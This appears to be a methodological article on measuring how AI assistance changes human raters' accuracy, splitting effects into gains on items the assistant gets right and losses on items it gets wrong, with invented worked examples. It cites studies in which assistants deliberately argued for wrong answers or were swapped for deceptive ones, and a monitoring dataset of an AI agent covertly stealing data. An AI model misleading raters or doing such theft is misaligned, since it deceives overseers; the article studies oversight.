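# Measuring Whether AI Assistance Makes Human Labels More Accurate

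## Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A rater is a person who looks at an item, for example a chatbot's answer or a piece of code, and gives it a label such as "accurate", "contains a bug" or "better than the other answer". AI developers collect many of these labels to train their systems and to measure how well they work. As the items get harder to judge, developers and researchers have begun to give raters an AI assistant, whose output the rater sees before deciding. The assistant corrects some of the rater's mistakes and causes others. A single accuracy figure combines these two effects, so it can rise even when raters get much worse on the items where the assistant is wrong.

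### What raters do and why they get help

The best-known use of labels in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues describe in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Raters compare outputs from a language model, the developer trains a second model (the reward model) to predict which outputs raters prefer, and the reward model's scores guide further training of the language model. Raters' habits can therefore affect how the language model behaves. For example, reward models have a known bias towards long answers, and Shah and colleagues suggest that raters who are tired, or who can't judge the content, may make it worse by treating length as a sign of quality.

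Labels are also used in evaluation. To measure how often a chatbot states falsehoods, a developer needs someone to decide which statements are false. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that even when an AI does the rating, developers still use human judgements to train and check the AI rater.

In a study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, each rater got one sentence from a response by Gemini, Google's AI model, researched it online and rated it "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Unsupported", "Disputed" or "Doesn't require attribution". The researchers counted every rating except "Accurate" as inaccurate and compared the result with a reference label from high-quality human raters, which they treated as correct. Even with only one sentence to check and access to the web, ordinary raters working alone matched the reference label about three times in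 four.

Longer outputs are harder to verify. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify one, so a single label would be prohibitively expensive. If a second AI picks out a few suspect lines, a lawyer only has to decide whether those lines contain a flaw.

AI assistance takes several forms. A verdict is the assistant's own label for the item, sometimes with a confidence score. A critique points to particular faults. Evidence consists of search results or quotations that bear on the item, with no conclusion attached. An assistant can also present arguments for both sides, as in debate, where two copies of an AI attack each other's answers in front of a human judge. Researchers combine these forms and have tried others, such as showing the two or three most likely answers or splitting the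 item into subtasks. The forms differ most in how much judgement they leave to the rater. Shah and colleagues worry that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may end up always deferring, which could cancel the benefit of having a person involved.

### The four cases

Each item falls into one of four cases, depending on whether a rater working alone would label it correctly and whether the assistant is right.

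| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater right unaided** | Help confirms a correct label | Help can cause a mistake |
| **Rater wrong unaided** | Help can correct a mistake | Help can reinforce a mistake |

When items have only two possible labels, the rater and the assistant disagree in two of these cells, and the rater either switches to the assistant's label or keeps their own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names each outcome. If the rater starts out wrong and the assistant is right, switching is "correct AI reliance" and not switching is "incorrect self-reliance". If the rater starts out right and the assistant is wrong, switching is over-reliance and not switching is "correct self-reliance". When the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the rater relied on the assistant, because the rater might have given the same answer anyway.

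Agreement between a person and an AI can still do harm when both are wrong, because it gives the person no reason to look again. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) studies this "false confirmation" among pathologists. It cites an earlier study by Rosenbacke in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of those physicians revised their own wrong diagnosis after the AI agreed with it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all the errors.

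Real counts for the two disagreement cells come from Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 560 assisted assessments, correct advice turned a wrong answer into a right one 29 times, and wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one 38 times. Yet the experts' average distance from the true percentage shrank, from 13.55 points to 11.74 when they had no time limit. So the average improved while the advice broke more threshold decisions than it repaired. (Some of those 67 switches may have little to do with the AI, since people who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart,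 will not always agree with themselves.)

### Gain, loss and net effect

Often a study has only one answer from each rater on each item, so nobody can sort the items into the four cells directly. What researchers can do is compare two groups of ratings, an unaided arm and an assisted arm, separately for the items the assistant gets right and the items it gets wrong. This yields two numbers:

- **Gain (G)** is assisted minus unaided rater accuracy on assistant-right items.
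- **Loss (L)** is unaided minus assisted rater accuracy on assistant-wrong items.

If the assistant is right on a share p of all items, the change in overall accuracy is the net effect:

net effect = pG − (1 − p)L

Each number is a net figure. The loss is the share of items the assistant gets wrong on which its help changes a labeler's answer from right to wrong, minus the share on which it changes the answer from wrong to right. The loss can be negative, because an assistant may find sound evidence and still reach the wrong verdict, a possibility that Jain and colleagues raise about their own fact-checking assistant.

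Take an invented batch of 100 items with two possible labels each. The assistant labels 80 correctly and 20 wrongly.

| | Items | Right, unaided arm | Right, assisted arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Assistant wrong | 20 | 12 | 7 |
| All | 100 | 72 | 79 |

Overall accuracy rises from 72% to 79% with assistance, and that figure alone would make the assistant look like a success. On the 80 items the assistant got right, raters' accuracy rises from 60/80 to 72/80, a gain of 0.15. But on the 20 items it got wrong, their accuracy falls from 12/20 to 7/20, a loss of 0.25. The net effect is 0.8 × 0.15 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.07. The share of raters' errors that matched a mistake by the assistant also rises, from 8 of 28 in the unaided arm to 13 of 21 in the assisted arm.

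The seven-point gain depends on the assistant's accuracy as well as on the raters. If the gain and loss stay the same but the assistant is right on only 60 items, the net effect is 0.6 × 0.15 − 0.4 × 0.25 = −0.01. Gains and losses cancel at an accuracy somewhere between 60% and 80%. An average measured with one assistant therefore doesn't apply to a better or worse one, even if raters respond to right and wrong advice the same way.

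Over-reliance is following the assistant when it is wrong, and under-reliance is failing to follow it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the terms the same way. In the invented batch, assisted raters ended up with the assistant's wrong label on 13 items and departed from its correct label on 8. Unaided raters would have got 8 of those 13 wrong anyway, so the loss counts only the other 5. Jain and colleagues build the same correction into their definition of over-reliance, which compares the errors that assisted and unaided raters make on items the assistant gets wrong.

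Counting how often raters agree with the assistant does not distinguish corrections from new mistakes. In the example, agreement rises from 68 items to 85, and of the 17 extra agreements, 12 are corrections and 5 are new mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* makes the related point that people who always follow an accurate system will perform well without relying on it appropriately.

Two well-studied habits help explain why raters follow bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to contrary information. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour whatever fits one's existing beliefs. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) expect both to matter in checking AI outputs, where people often assume that the system knows more than they do.

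### Three different questions

Whether assistance works can mean three things: whether assisted raters are more accurate than unaided raters, whether they are more accurate than the AI alone, and whether they still catch the AI's mistakes. In the invented batch, assisted raters label 79 items correctly, compared with 72 for unaided raters and 80 for the AI alone. They catch 7 of the AI's 20 mistakes, down from 12 without assistance.

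Most of the evidence compares people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also had a figure for the AI alone, it fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever was better, the person or the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) had found the same pattern, mostly with older kinds of AI. It called beating the person alone "human augmentation" and beating both the person and the AI "human-AI synergy". The pooled studies cover writing and other creative work as well as decisions, and their results vary enormously, so neither average predicts much about a particular labelling job.

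Even a team that beats both the person and the AI may be poor at catching the AI's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a language model did better than either alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond one turn of conversation were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues think the team may have succeeded partly because people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy requires no skill at telling a good argument from a bad one. It works as long as people know things the model doesn't, so its advantage shrinks as models learn more.

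*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the three answers differ. On 122 test items for which the AI had low confidence, raters were shown the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% unaided to 38.3%, but the AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one item in 122. The raters had mostly got better at adopting correct suggestions, rather than at catching mistakes. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant.

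An average can also hide a benefit. Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage for the forms of help they tested, yet in one of their studies people who read arguments for both answers became more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Sometimes all three answers are fairly good. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked default judgments (court rulings against a party who fails to respond) one legal requirement at a time. Unaided reviewers did worse than the AI on every requirement, but with its help they did better than the AI on most. They caught most of its wrong recommendations, and following the correct ones helped them more than accepting the remaining wrong ones hurt.

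The importance of catching mistakes depends on what the labels are for. If a developer needs a batch of correct labels and all errors are equally serious, the right things to look at are the net effect and whether a rater is needed at all. In the invented batch, a rater who always copied the assistant would score 80, better than either arm, but would catch no mistakes and so be useless to a developer who employs raters to find out where an AI goes wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, warn that if assistance leads people to reproduce a model's errors, human-reviewed feedback may still reward incorrect or unsafe behaviour. With both kinds of assistance they tested, overall accuracy was within two points of the unaided figure, but accuracy on the items the model got wrong was below 22%, compared with more than 36% without help.

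## Designing the comparison

Gain and loss are both differences from unaided accuracy, so a study has to measure raters' accuracy with and without help on the same items. The items an assistant gets wrong tend to be harder for people too. Among the low-confidence items that Jain and colleagues studied, unaided raters were right 71.3% of the time when the assistant was right and 61.5% of the time when it was wrong. With only an assisted arm, a researcher would see poor accuracy on the items the assistant got wrong but couldn't tell how much of it the assistant had caused.

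### Separate groups or the same people twice

One option is to assign separate groups of raters to the two arms. Random assignment matters because the groups may differ in skill. Shi and colleagues collected the data for their arms in separate studies and could not establish from their records that assignment was random, so they call the differences between arms observational.

Groups can also differ because they work at different times. Jain and colleagues ran a new unaided arm in each main wave of their study, and raters improved with practice. On the low-confidence items, unaided accuracy rose from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1% in the third. Third-wave raters who saw the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, scored 70.0%. That is 4.1 points below the unaided arm in the same wave, but it would look like a 2.7-point improvement if compared with the second wave's unaided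 arm.

If a study combines several ratings into a majority vote, the assisted and unaided arms need the same number of ratings per item. In Jain and colleagues' first wave, voting alone raised unaided accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. Shi and colleagues accidentally included old ratings with no assistance label in their unaided arm, which gave it 7.26 ratings per question on one fact-checking dataset, compared with about 3.15 in the assisted arms. The extra ratings made the unaided arm's majority vote more accurate, and this reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the researchers removed the old ratings.

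The other option is to have the same people answer before and after they see the advice, as Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) did in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* Differences in skill between groups then don't affect the comparison, and the researcher can see which answers each person changed. But committing to an answer first can make people rely less on the advice that follows. If the advice makes raters less accurate, this design may therefore underestimate the loss for a job in which they see the advice straight away.

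Some people would also have switched answers without any advice, as the pathologists who judged each image twice may have done. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a formula. Participants answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The researchers assumed that a participant with confidence c, on a scale from 0 to 1, would switch by chance with probability (1 − c)/2, which came to 40% on the low-confidence questions that mattered most. Because this figure depends on an assumption about how people guess, it would be better to measure the rate with a group that answers twice with no advice in between.

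Before-and-after designs can also confuse the effect of the advice with the effects of whatever else happens between the two measurements. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants gave a first estimate, read the model's answer and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Nobody did the research without having seen the answer, so the experiment can be used to compare two kinds of help, but it has no unaided group against which to measure a loss of accuracy. When labellers see the advice from the start, randomly assigning them to groups with and without it, working at the same time, is safer.

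### Mistaken reference labels

Errors in the reference labels distort results more on the items the assistant got wrong than on those it got right. Suppose an assistant is right on 450 of 500 two-choice items, and a random 4% of the reference labels are wrong. Then 18 of its correct answers are marked as errors, and 2 of its 50 errors are marked as correct. The assistant-wrong slice has 66 items, but the assistant was actually right on 18 of them (27%). In the assistant-right slice, only 2 of 434 items are misclassified.

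On those 18 items, a rater who follows correct advice is counted as misled, so a real gain is measured as a loss of the same size. If the assistant has a true gain of 0.15 and never misleads anyone (a true loss of zero), the measured loss on its errors will still be 18/66 × 0.15, or about 0.04.

Reference labels can answer a different question from the one raters were asked, or depend on context raters didn't see. Shi and colleagues examined one item on which raters seemed to have over-relied on the model's verdict that an AI agent had behaved suspiciously. The transcript did contain the data theft the model described, but the label seems to have recorded whether the agent's hidden task succeeded rather than whether it had behaved suspiciously. In another of their datasets, the reference label was the preference of a person who had taken part in the conversation, but raters saw only part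 of it. When the assistant objected that a question about a movie came out of nowhere, it may have lacked the earlier messages.

Jain and colleagues used the majority vote of three trained fact-checkers as their reference label and discarded any sentence that one of the three thought needed no assessment. As a further safeguard, experts can re-examine the items on which the assistant and the reference label disagree, without being told which answer came from where. They should also re-examine a random sample of the items on which the two agree, because otherwise corrections to the reference label can only raise the assistant's measured accuracy.

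### Deciding whether the assistant was right

The same model can give several answers to one item, and a rater may see only part of its output, so comparing the assistant's answer with the reference label may not show whether the assistance raters saw was correct.

Many studies already have benchmark answers that the model produced on its own in a separate run. Shi and colleagues used these answers to decide which items counted as assistant-right. In two of their datasets, the benchmark models could search the web, but the assistants that raters saw could not. The assistant may therefore have given bad advice on an item that counts as assistant-right. This kind of mismatch could explain part of the 26-point fall in accuracy on their search questions among raters who saw a list of candidate answers.

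Another example is a puzzle about the birth years of Danish film-makers. The model's final answer was correct, so the item counted as assistant-right. But the three raters saw a set of sub-questions, some already filled in, instead of that answer. Each rater started from a different filled-in fact and arrived at a different wrong director.

Mismatches of this kind make both effects look smaller. Suppose the raters in fact saw correct advice on a fifth of the items that the benchmark answer places in the assistant-wrong slice. Those items contribute a gain, and the measured loss becomes 0.8L − 0.2G. With a true loss of 0.25 and a true gain of 0.15, the study would report a loss of 0.17. (Mistaken reference labels push the other way, because they add the gain to the loss instead of subtracting it.)

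To measure how advice affects raters, researchers should score the advice the raters saw. This is simplest if they generate one output per item beforehand and show it to everyone. If the assistant writes a new answer for each rater, it can be right for one and wrong for another, so the unaided ratings for that item don't belong to a single slice. Jain and colleagues sampled their model 50 times per sentence, scored the majority verdict of the valid samples, and displayed one of the samples that had reached that verdict, so the displayed output always matched the scored verdict.

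The benchmark answer is still useful when a developer wants to know which form of help leaves people best able to correct a particular model, because the arms must be compared on the same list of that model's errors. Shi and colleagues held the benchmark answers fixed for this reason. A study can report both splits, as long as it does not present the benchmark split as a record of what raters saw.

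Splitting items by whether the assistant's final verdict is right causes a different problem when people also see the assistant's evidence, or see only the evidence. Jain and colleagues' assistant broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, judged each claim and then gave an overall verdict. It could find the right quotations but misjudge one claim, so an item could count as assistant-wrong even when the evidence was good. Among people who saw only search results and quotations, accuracy on the assistant-wrong items was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided people, but the difference was not statistically significant. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of splitting by the final verdict.

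Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In a hypothetical set of 100 items with wrong verdicts, the evidence is sound on 40 and raises raters' accuracy by 15 points. On the other 60, it is misleading and lowers accuracy by 10 points. The average loss in accuracy over all 100 items is 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.15 = 0, even though the evidence affected raters on every item.

The table shows where some typical items end up under each rule.

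| What happened | By benchmark answer | By verdict shown | By evidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark model searched and was right; the assistant couldn't search, gave a wrong verdict and offered misleading reasons | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Both gave the wrong verdict, but the assistant's quotations settle the matter correctly | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Both gave the right verdict, but the assistant's quotations point the other way | Right | Right | Wrong |
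| The model's answer was right; raters saw only misleading sub-questions | Right | No verdict shown | Wrong |

Scoring evidence takes extra work because someone has to judge whether it points towards the reference label. Recchia and colleagues did a version of this for research guidelines that a model had written to help people check its answers. For each of the 12 questions the model got wrong, an expert marked which of its six guidelines were likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction. On average, 39% of the guidelines qualified, and only 55% of those the model had rated "high priority" did. These results give a much better idea of why the guidelines didn't help than knowing only that the model's answers were wrong.

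### Getting enough wrong items

A good assistant makes few mistakes, which leaves little data on the slice that matters most for oversight. With 500 items and an assistant that is 90% accurate, there are 50 assistant-wrong items. Suppose each gets one rating per arm and accuracy is near 60% in both. The 95% interval around the loss extends this far on either side:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.19

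A measured loss of 10 points has an interval from a 9-point gain to a 29-point loss. On the 450 items where the assistant was right, the margin is only about plus or minus 6 points. A study of this size will therefore usually detect a sizeable gain but miss an equally large loss, and a careless reader will conclude that the assistant does no harm.

The study needs roughly 375 items that the assistant gets wrong, or 3,750 items in total at the natural error rate, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point loss. This calculation treats all ratings as independent. But each rater labels many items, which tends to widen the interval, and both arms use the same items, which tends to narrow it. An interval that resamples both raters and items, as Shi and colleagues used for their individual ratings, accounts for both effects.

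Adding more ratings to the same 50 items helps only up to a point. Recchia and colleagues had 106 participants, who gave well over a thousand answers to the 12 questions that the AI model got wrong. But in the researchers' statistical analysis, questions differed from one another about three times as much as participants did. With only 12 questions, a different set of mistakes by the same AI model could have given quite a different result.

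Researchers can narrow the interval around the loss without collecting more ratings by oversampling the assistant's errors, which means including more assistant-wrong items than would turn up naturally. If a researcher has reference labels for a pool of 5,000 items and the assistant is 90% accurate, about 500 errors are available. A study could take 250 of them at random, along with 250 of the items the assistant got right. This shrinks the interval from 19 points to about 9.

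In this invented example, the assistant raises label accuracy by 10 points on the items it gets right and lowers it by 20 points on the items it gets wrong. Each slice is a random sample of its kind of item, so the gain and the loss need no correction, but the overall average does.

| | Share of study | Natural share | Unaided accuracy | Assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 50% | 90% | 75% | 85% |
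| Assistant wrong | 50% | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| Unweighted average | | | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Weighted to natural shares | | | 73.5% | 80.5% |

The assistant lowers accuracy by 5 points in the raw study average but raises it by 7 points at the natural error rate. If some errors were more likely to be selected than others, each item needs a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. For example, if the study includes every low-confidence error but only a fifth of the confident ones, each confident error counts five times.

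Other ways of obtaining errors change which kinds of errors the sample contains. Choosing items on which the AI has low confidence finds errors efficiently. Jain and colleagues report that the 280 items with the lowest confidence made up 15% of their set and contained nearly half of the assistant's mistakes. But such a sample includes no confident mistakes, and people may react differently to those. Choosing hard tasks has a similar drawback. Shi and colleagues used only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected two otherwise attractive ones because it scored about 96%. This gave them around 1,370 errors by one model, all from tasks that are difficult for models. Researchers can also plant as many errors as they like, but raters may not treat planted errors the same way as natural ones.

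### When the error rate changes the raters

Weighting corrects the mix of items but not the behaviour of raters who have learned to distrust the assistant after an hour in which it was wrong half the time.

Recchia and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing how often the AI adviser is right. Earlier experiments on AI debate often used an adviser that argued for the correct answer exactly half the time. This gives equal statistical power on right and wrong advice, but it cannot capture the bias that comes from knowing the AI is usually right, which may be the main problem in real use. Their own model was right on 75% of questions, and they told participants that it was correct most of the time but not always.

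Jones and colleagues measured how much an assistant's track record affects its ability to persuade people. Each participant had four conversations with an assistant that was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the participant. When it argued for a wrong answer, it persuaded 96% of participants whose earlier advice had been perfect and 71% of those whose advice had been right half the time. These percentages are based on only 24 and 21 people, and participants felt sure about the early questions, which made the assistant's record easy to notice. Still, both groups faced the same kind of bad advice, and a study that fixed its assistant at 50% would have found a much smaller loss in accuracy than one whose assistant had seemed reliable.

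Participants favoured the better assistant only when they got feedback. Across all the experiments, participants who got feedback were persuaded 67% of the time by the helpful assistant and 21% of the time by the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Labelling jobs seldom have an answer key to base feedback on, because having one would make the labels unnecessary. This might suggest that an artificial error rate does little harm as long as raters get no feedback.

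Oversampling errors may lower trust, however, by making the assistant disagree with raters more often. In an ordinary labelling job, an assistant that makes more mistakes will also disagree more often with a competent rater, and raters can see disagreement without an answer key. In Jones and colleagues' first four conversations, by contrast, the assistant agreed with the participant exactly twice, however accurate it was. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) reports that an adviser's rate of agreement influences trust even when people get feedback on every trial.

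Even if raters' behaviour doesn't change, the average depends on the AI error rate the researcher picks, as in the invented batch of 100 items. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 comparison of interfaces for AI advice drawn from several kinds of data, kept the AI at 75% correct and reported following and overriding separately. With one interface, participants followed 67.8% of correct advice and overrode 43.8% of incorrect advice. With another, they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. At 75% accuracy, the second interface's rate of appropriate responses is about five percentage points higher. If the AI had been right half the time and people had behaved the same way, its advantage would have been less than one point.

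What researchers tell raters about the source of advice can also affect how much it helps. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave people identical advice about which period a painting came from, with an icon of either a computer or a person. Accuracy rose by 11.8 points with the computer icon and by 7.1 with the human one, because people acted on the advice more often when they thought a computer had produced it. On a sarcasm task, where most people expected humans to do better, they acted more often on advice with the human icon.

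The same researchers also told different groups that the painting advice was 65%, 80% or 95% accurate, when its expected accuracy was 76.6%. People in the 65% and 80% groups were more inclined to act on advice that looked confident, but this tendency was not statistically significant in the 95% group. The accuracy figure people are given can therefore change which pieces of advice they act on, as well as how much they trust the adviser overall. The instructions in a study should match what raters will be told in the real job, including any warnings.

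A study can get both realistic trust and enough errors by starting with a normal run of items and putting the extra errors at the end. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) did something similar, silently replacing the regular assistant with a deceptive one in the last round. Accuracy dropped to around 20% on questions whose relevant video segments participants had not watched. This design shows how people treat bad advice from a source they have come to trust, but raters may also be tired or practised by the time the errors appear, so the unaided arm has to see the items in the same order. As another check, a study can randomly assign raters to either a natural mix of items or one enriched with errors. If the loss differs between the two, the enriched figure does not apply to the real job.

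### What to fix in advance

Researchers who can split their items in several ways can find a favourable split by chance. Before collecting ratings, they should write down what counts as the assistant being right and save the outputs they will score. They should also set any confidence cutoff on separate data. Jain and colleagues chose theirs from the values that gave the highest combined accuracy on their evaluation set, and they list the lack of a separate set as a key limitation.

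The main tests should be on the gain and the loss, with a sample size calculated for the items the assistant gets wrong. Recchia and colleagues registered three hypotheses in advance and used simulation to choose a number of participants that would detect an 8% improvement in correct answers overall. That calculation doesn't ensure that the sample was large enough to detect an effect on the 12 questions the model got wrong, and their comparison of right and wrong advice was exploratory. Their results also show why registration is useful. In the first of two recruitment waves, participants with research guidelines did significantly worse than those without. The second wave showed no significant difference, and neither did the combined data, which the registered test used. Without a registered test, they could have reported the first wave as a finding of harm.

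The rules also need to cover whole datasets. Shi and colleagues removed two datasets they had initially included, one because it was unrealistic and slow to label and the other because it overlapped with a third dataset. They disclosed both decisions and warned that removing datasets afterwards makes results of this kind impossible to reproduce.

Excluding single answers is just as risky, because assistance can change how many answers are excluded. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films and let them decline to answer. In their first study, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult an AI, although its advice was nearly always wrong. Dropping the "I don't know" answers would therefore remove far more data from the unassisted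 arm than from the assisted one.

The way a study scores "don't know" answers can determine whether assistance appears to raise or lower accuracy. Suppose 100 unaided ratings include 40 right, 24 wrong and 36 "don't know", and 100 assisted ratings include 52 right, 42 wrong and 6 "don't know". If "don't know" counts as wrong, assistance raises accuracy from 40% to 52%. If the researcher drops those answers, accuracy falls from 62.5% to 55.3%. Jain and colleagues counted "Can't confidently assess" as wrong and asked raters to avoid it. That is reasonable if the job needs a label every time, but less so if an unsure rater can pass the item to someone else. In that case, the study should report "don't know" as a separate outcome.

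Software can exclude answers without anyone deciding to. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues' program accepted only answers typed in a strict format. The assisted screens guided raters into that format but the unaided screen did not, so the program silently dropped 25.8% of the unaided ratings and 0.08% of those in one assisted arm. These exclusions accounted for most of that arm's apparent advantage. Counting the dropped answers in each arm before calculating accuracy will catch this kind of error.

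## Calculating gains and losses from the two slices

The calculation starts from four accuracies, one for each arm on each slice. In an invented study, an assistant labels 500 two-choice items and gets 440 right (88%). Each item receives one rating in each arm.

| | Items | Right, unaided arm | Right, assisted arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 440 | 330 (75%) | 374 (85%) |
| Assistant wrong | 60 | 36 (60%) | 27 (45%) |
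| All | 500 | 366 (73.2%) | 401 (80.2%) |

The two slices give the gain and the loss, and the assistant's accuracy combines them:

G = 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10

L = 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15

net effect = 0.88 × 0.10 − 0.12 × 0.15 = 0.088 − 0.018 = 0.07

The loss is 1.5 times the gain, but the assistant-right slice has more than seven times as many items, so overall accuracy rises by 7 points.

### Checking that the slices add up

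In each arm, the two slice accuracies, weighted by how often the assistant is right and wrong, must average back to the arm's total:

unaided: 0.88 × 0.75 + 0.12 × 0.60 = 0.732

assisted: 0.88 × 0.85 + 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.802

If they don't, the slices and the total probably come from different sets of ratings. For example, the total may come from majority votes and the slices from single ratings. The check can also fail when some items have more ratings than others. If the assistant-wrong items had three ratings each and the others only one, a plain average over ratings would give the assistant-wrong slice a weight of 180/620, or 29%, instead of the correct 12%. Averaging within each item first, and then across items, fixes this.

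The check works on published results too. Jain and colleagues give the unaided accuracy in their second wave as 67.3% in the text but 69.3% in a chart caption. Their assistant was right on 60.5% of the sentences, and unaided raters scored 71.3% on those and 61.5% on the rest. The weighted average is 67.4%, so the caption is almost certainly wrong.

The same sum can recover a missing figure. Shi and colleagues report that unaided groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of all items and on 36.7% of the items one model got wrong. The model was right on 65.3% of all items, so the groups must have been right on about 76% of those.

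### Testing the two effects

Real studies usually have many ratings from each rater and several of each item. These ratings are not independent, so a simple comparison of percentages will misjudge how much of a difference could be due to chance. The usual solution is a mixed-effects logistic regression, which predicts whether each rating is correct:

log-odds of a correct rating = b0 + b1 × assisted + b2 × right + b3 × assisted × right + rater effect + item effect

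"Assisted" is 1 for ratings in the assisted arm and 0 for the others, and "right" is 1 when the assistant is right about the item. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a correct rating divided by the chance of an incorrect one. Leaving out the rater and item effects for a moment, the invented table gives these coefficients:

| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| b0 | 0.41 | Log-odds that an unaided rater is correct on an assistant-wrong item (60%) |
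| b1 (arm) | −0.61 | Effect of assistance on assistant-wrong items, which is the loss with its sign reversed |
| b2 (assistant correctness) | 0.69 | How much easier unaided raters find the assistant-right items |
| b3 (interaction) | 1.24 | How much better the effect of assistance is on assistant-right items than on assistant-wrong ones |

The gain is b1 + b3, or 0.64 in log-odds. Software doesn't normally print a test of that sum, so Jain and colleagues fitted their model twice. The test of the arm coefficient is a test of the loss when assistant-wrong items are the baseline, and of the gain when assistant-right items are the baseline.

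The coefficient to check for harm is b1. The interaction, b3, is clearly significant in the invented study (p = 0.002), but this isn't evidence of harm, because an assistant with a gain of 0.10 and no loss would also have a positive interaction.

Log-odds also need converting to percentage points, because the same coefficient changes accuracy by more points near 50% than near 100%. A coefficient of −0.61 lowers an accuracy of 60% to 45%, but lowers 95% only to 91%. To convert them, an analyst can use the fitted model to predict every rating with and without assistance, then average the predictions within each slice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of ten datasets on AI-advised decisions, instead uses a linear model with the same kind of interaction, so its coefficients are already in points. In a linear model of the invented table, the interaction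 would be exactly G + L, or 0.25.

The rater effect accounts for differences in skill between raters, and the item effect accounts for differences in difficulty between items. Without the rater effect, assistance could seem to have an effect just because a few very good raters labeled many of the items in one arm. If assistance helps a lot on some items and does nothing on others, the model should also let the effect of assistance vary by item (a "random slope"). Otherwise its intervals apply only to this set of items and will be too narrow for a new set.

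Jain and colleagues included an effect for participants but none for sentences. Each arm had roughly four ratings per sentence, so one very misleading piece of advice could count several times as evidence of a loss. Their p-values are stronger evidence about those 280 sentences than about fact-checking in general.

### When the loss is not significant

As is usual, the invented study has few items on which the assistant was wrong, so its 15-point loss is not statistically significant (p = 0.10), although its smaller gain is. The 95% interval for the loss runs from a 3-point improvement to a 33-point loss, so the result is far from showing that the assistant does no harm.

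The significance threshold can also separate results that are nearly the same. Jain and colleagues report that showing raters the assistant's verdict and confidence significantly reduced accuracy where the assistant was wrong, with a coefficient of −0.356 and a p-value of 0.042. Another kind of assistance had a coefficient of −0.343, which just missed significance. Both coefficients amount to a loss of between eight and nine points from the raters' unaided accuracy of 61.5%, so the difference in significance is not good evidence that only one of these interfaces misleads people.

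To show that an assistant is harmless, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large a loss would be tolerable, and then show that the whole interval for the loss lies below that limit. Berger and colleagues use this kind of margin when they compare two ways of combining people and AI, and treat any difference within one percentage point as practically zero. Ruling out losses larger than one point would need an enormous study. Suppose the true loss is zero and raters are 60% accurate. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than 5 points, the study needs about 1,500 items the assistant gets wrong, with one rating per item in each arm, again treating the ratings as independent. At the invented assistant's error rate, finding that many means labelling around 12,500 items, unless the researcher oversamples errors.

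Most studies can't do this, but they can still report the estimated loss with its interval, so readers can see how large a loss is consistent with the data.

### Opportunity and risk

The gain and the loss describe how assistance affects raters. A developer who also keeps the assistant's own labels may want to know how accurate the two sets of labels could be when combined. Shi and colleagues measure this with two shares of all items. The opportunity (Ω) is the share on which the human is right and the AI is wrong, so choosing the human's answer corrects an error. The risk (R) is the share on which the human is wrong and the AI is right, so choosing the human's answer introduces an error.

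For the invented study, the shares are:

| | Unaided arm | Assisted arm |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 66.0% | 74.8% |
| Rater right, assistant wrong (Ω) | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Rater wrong, assistant right (R) | 22.0% | 13.2% |
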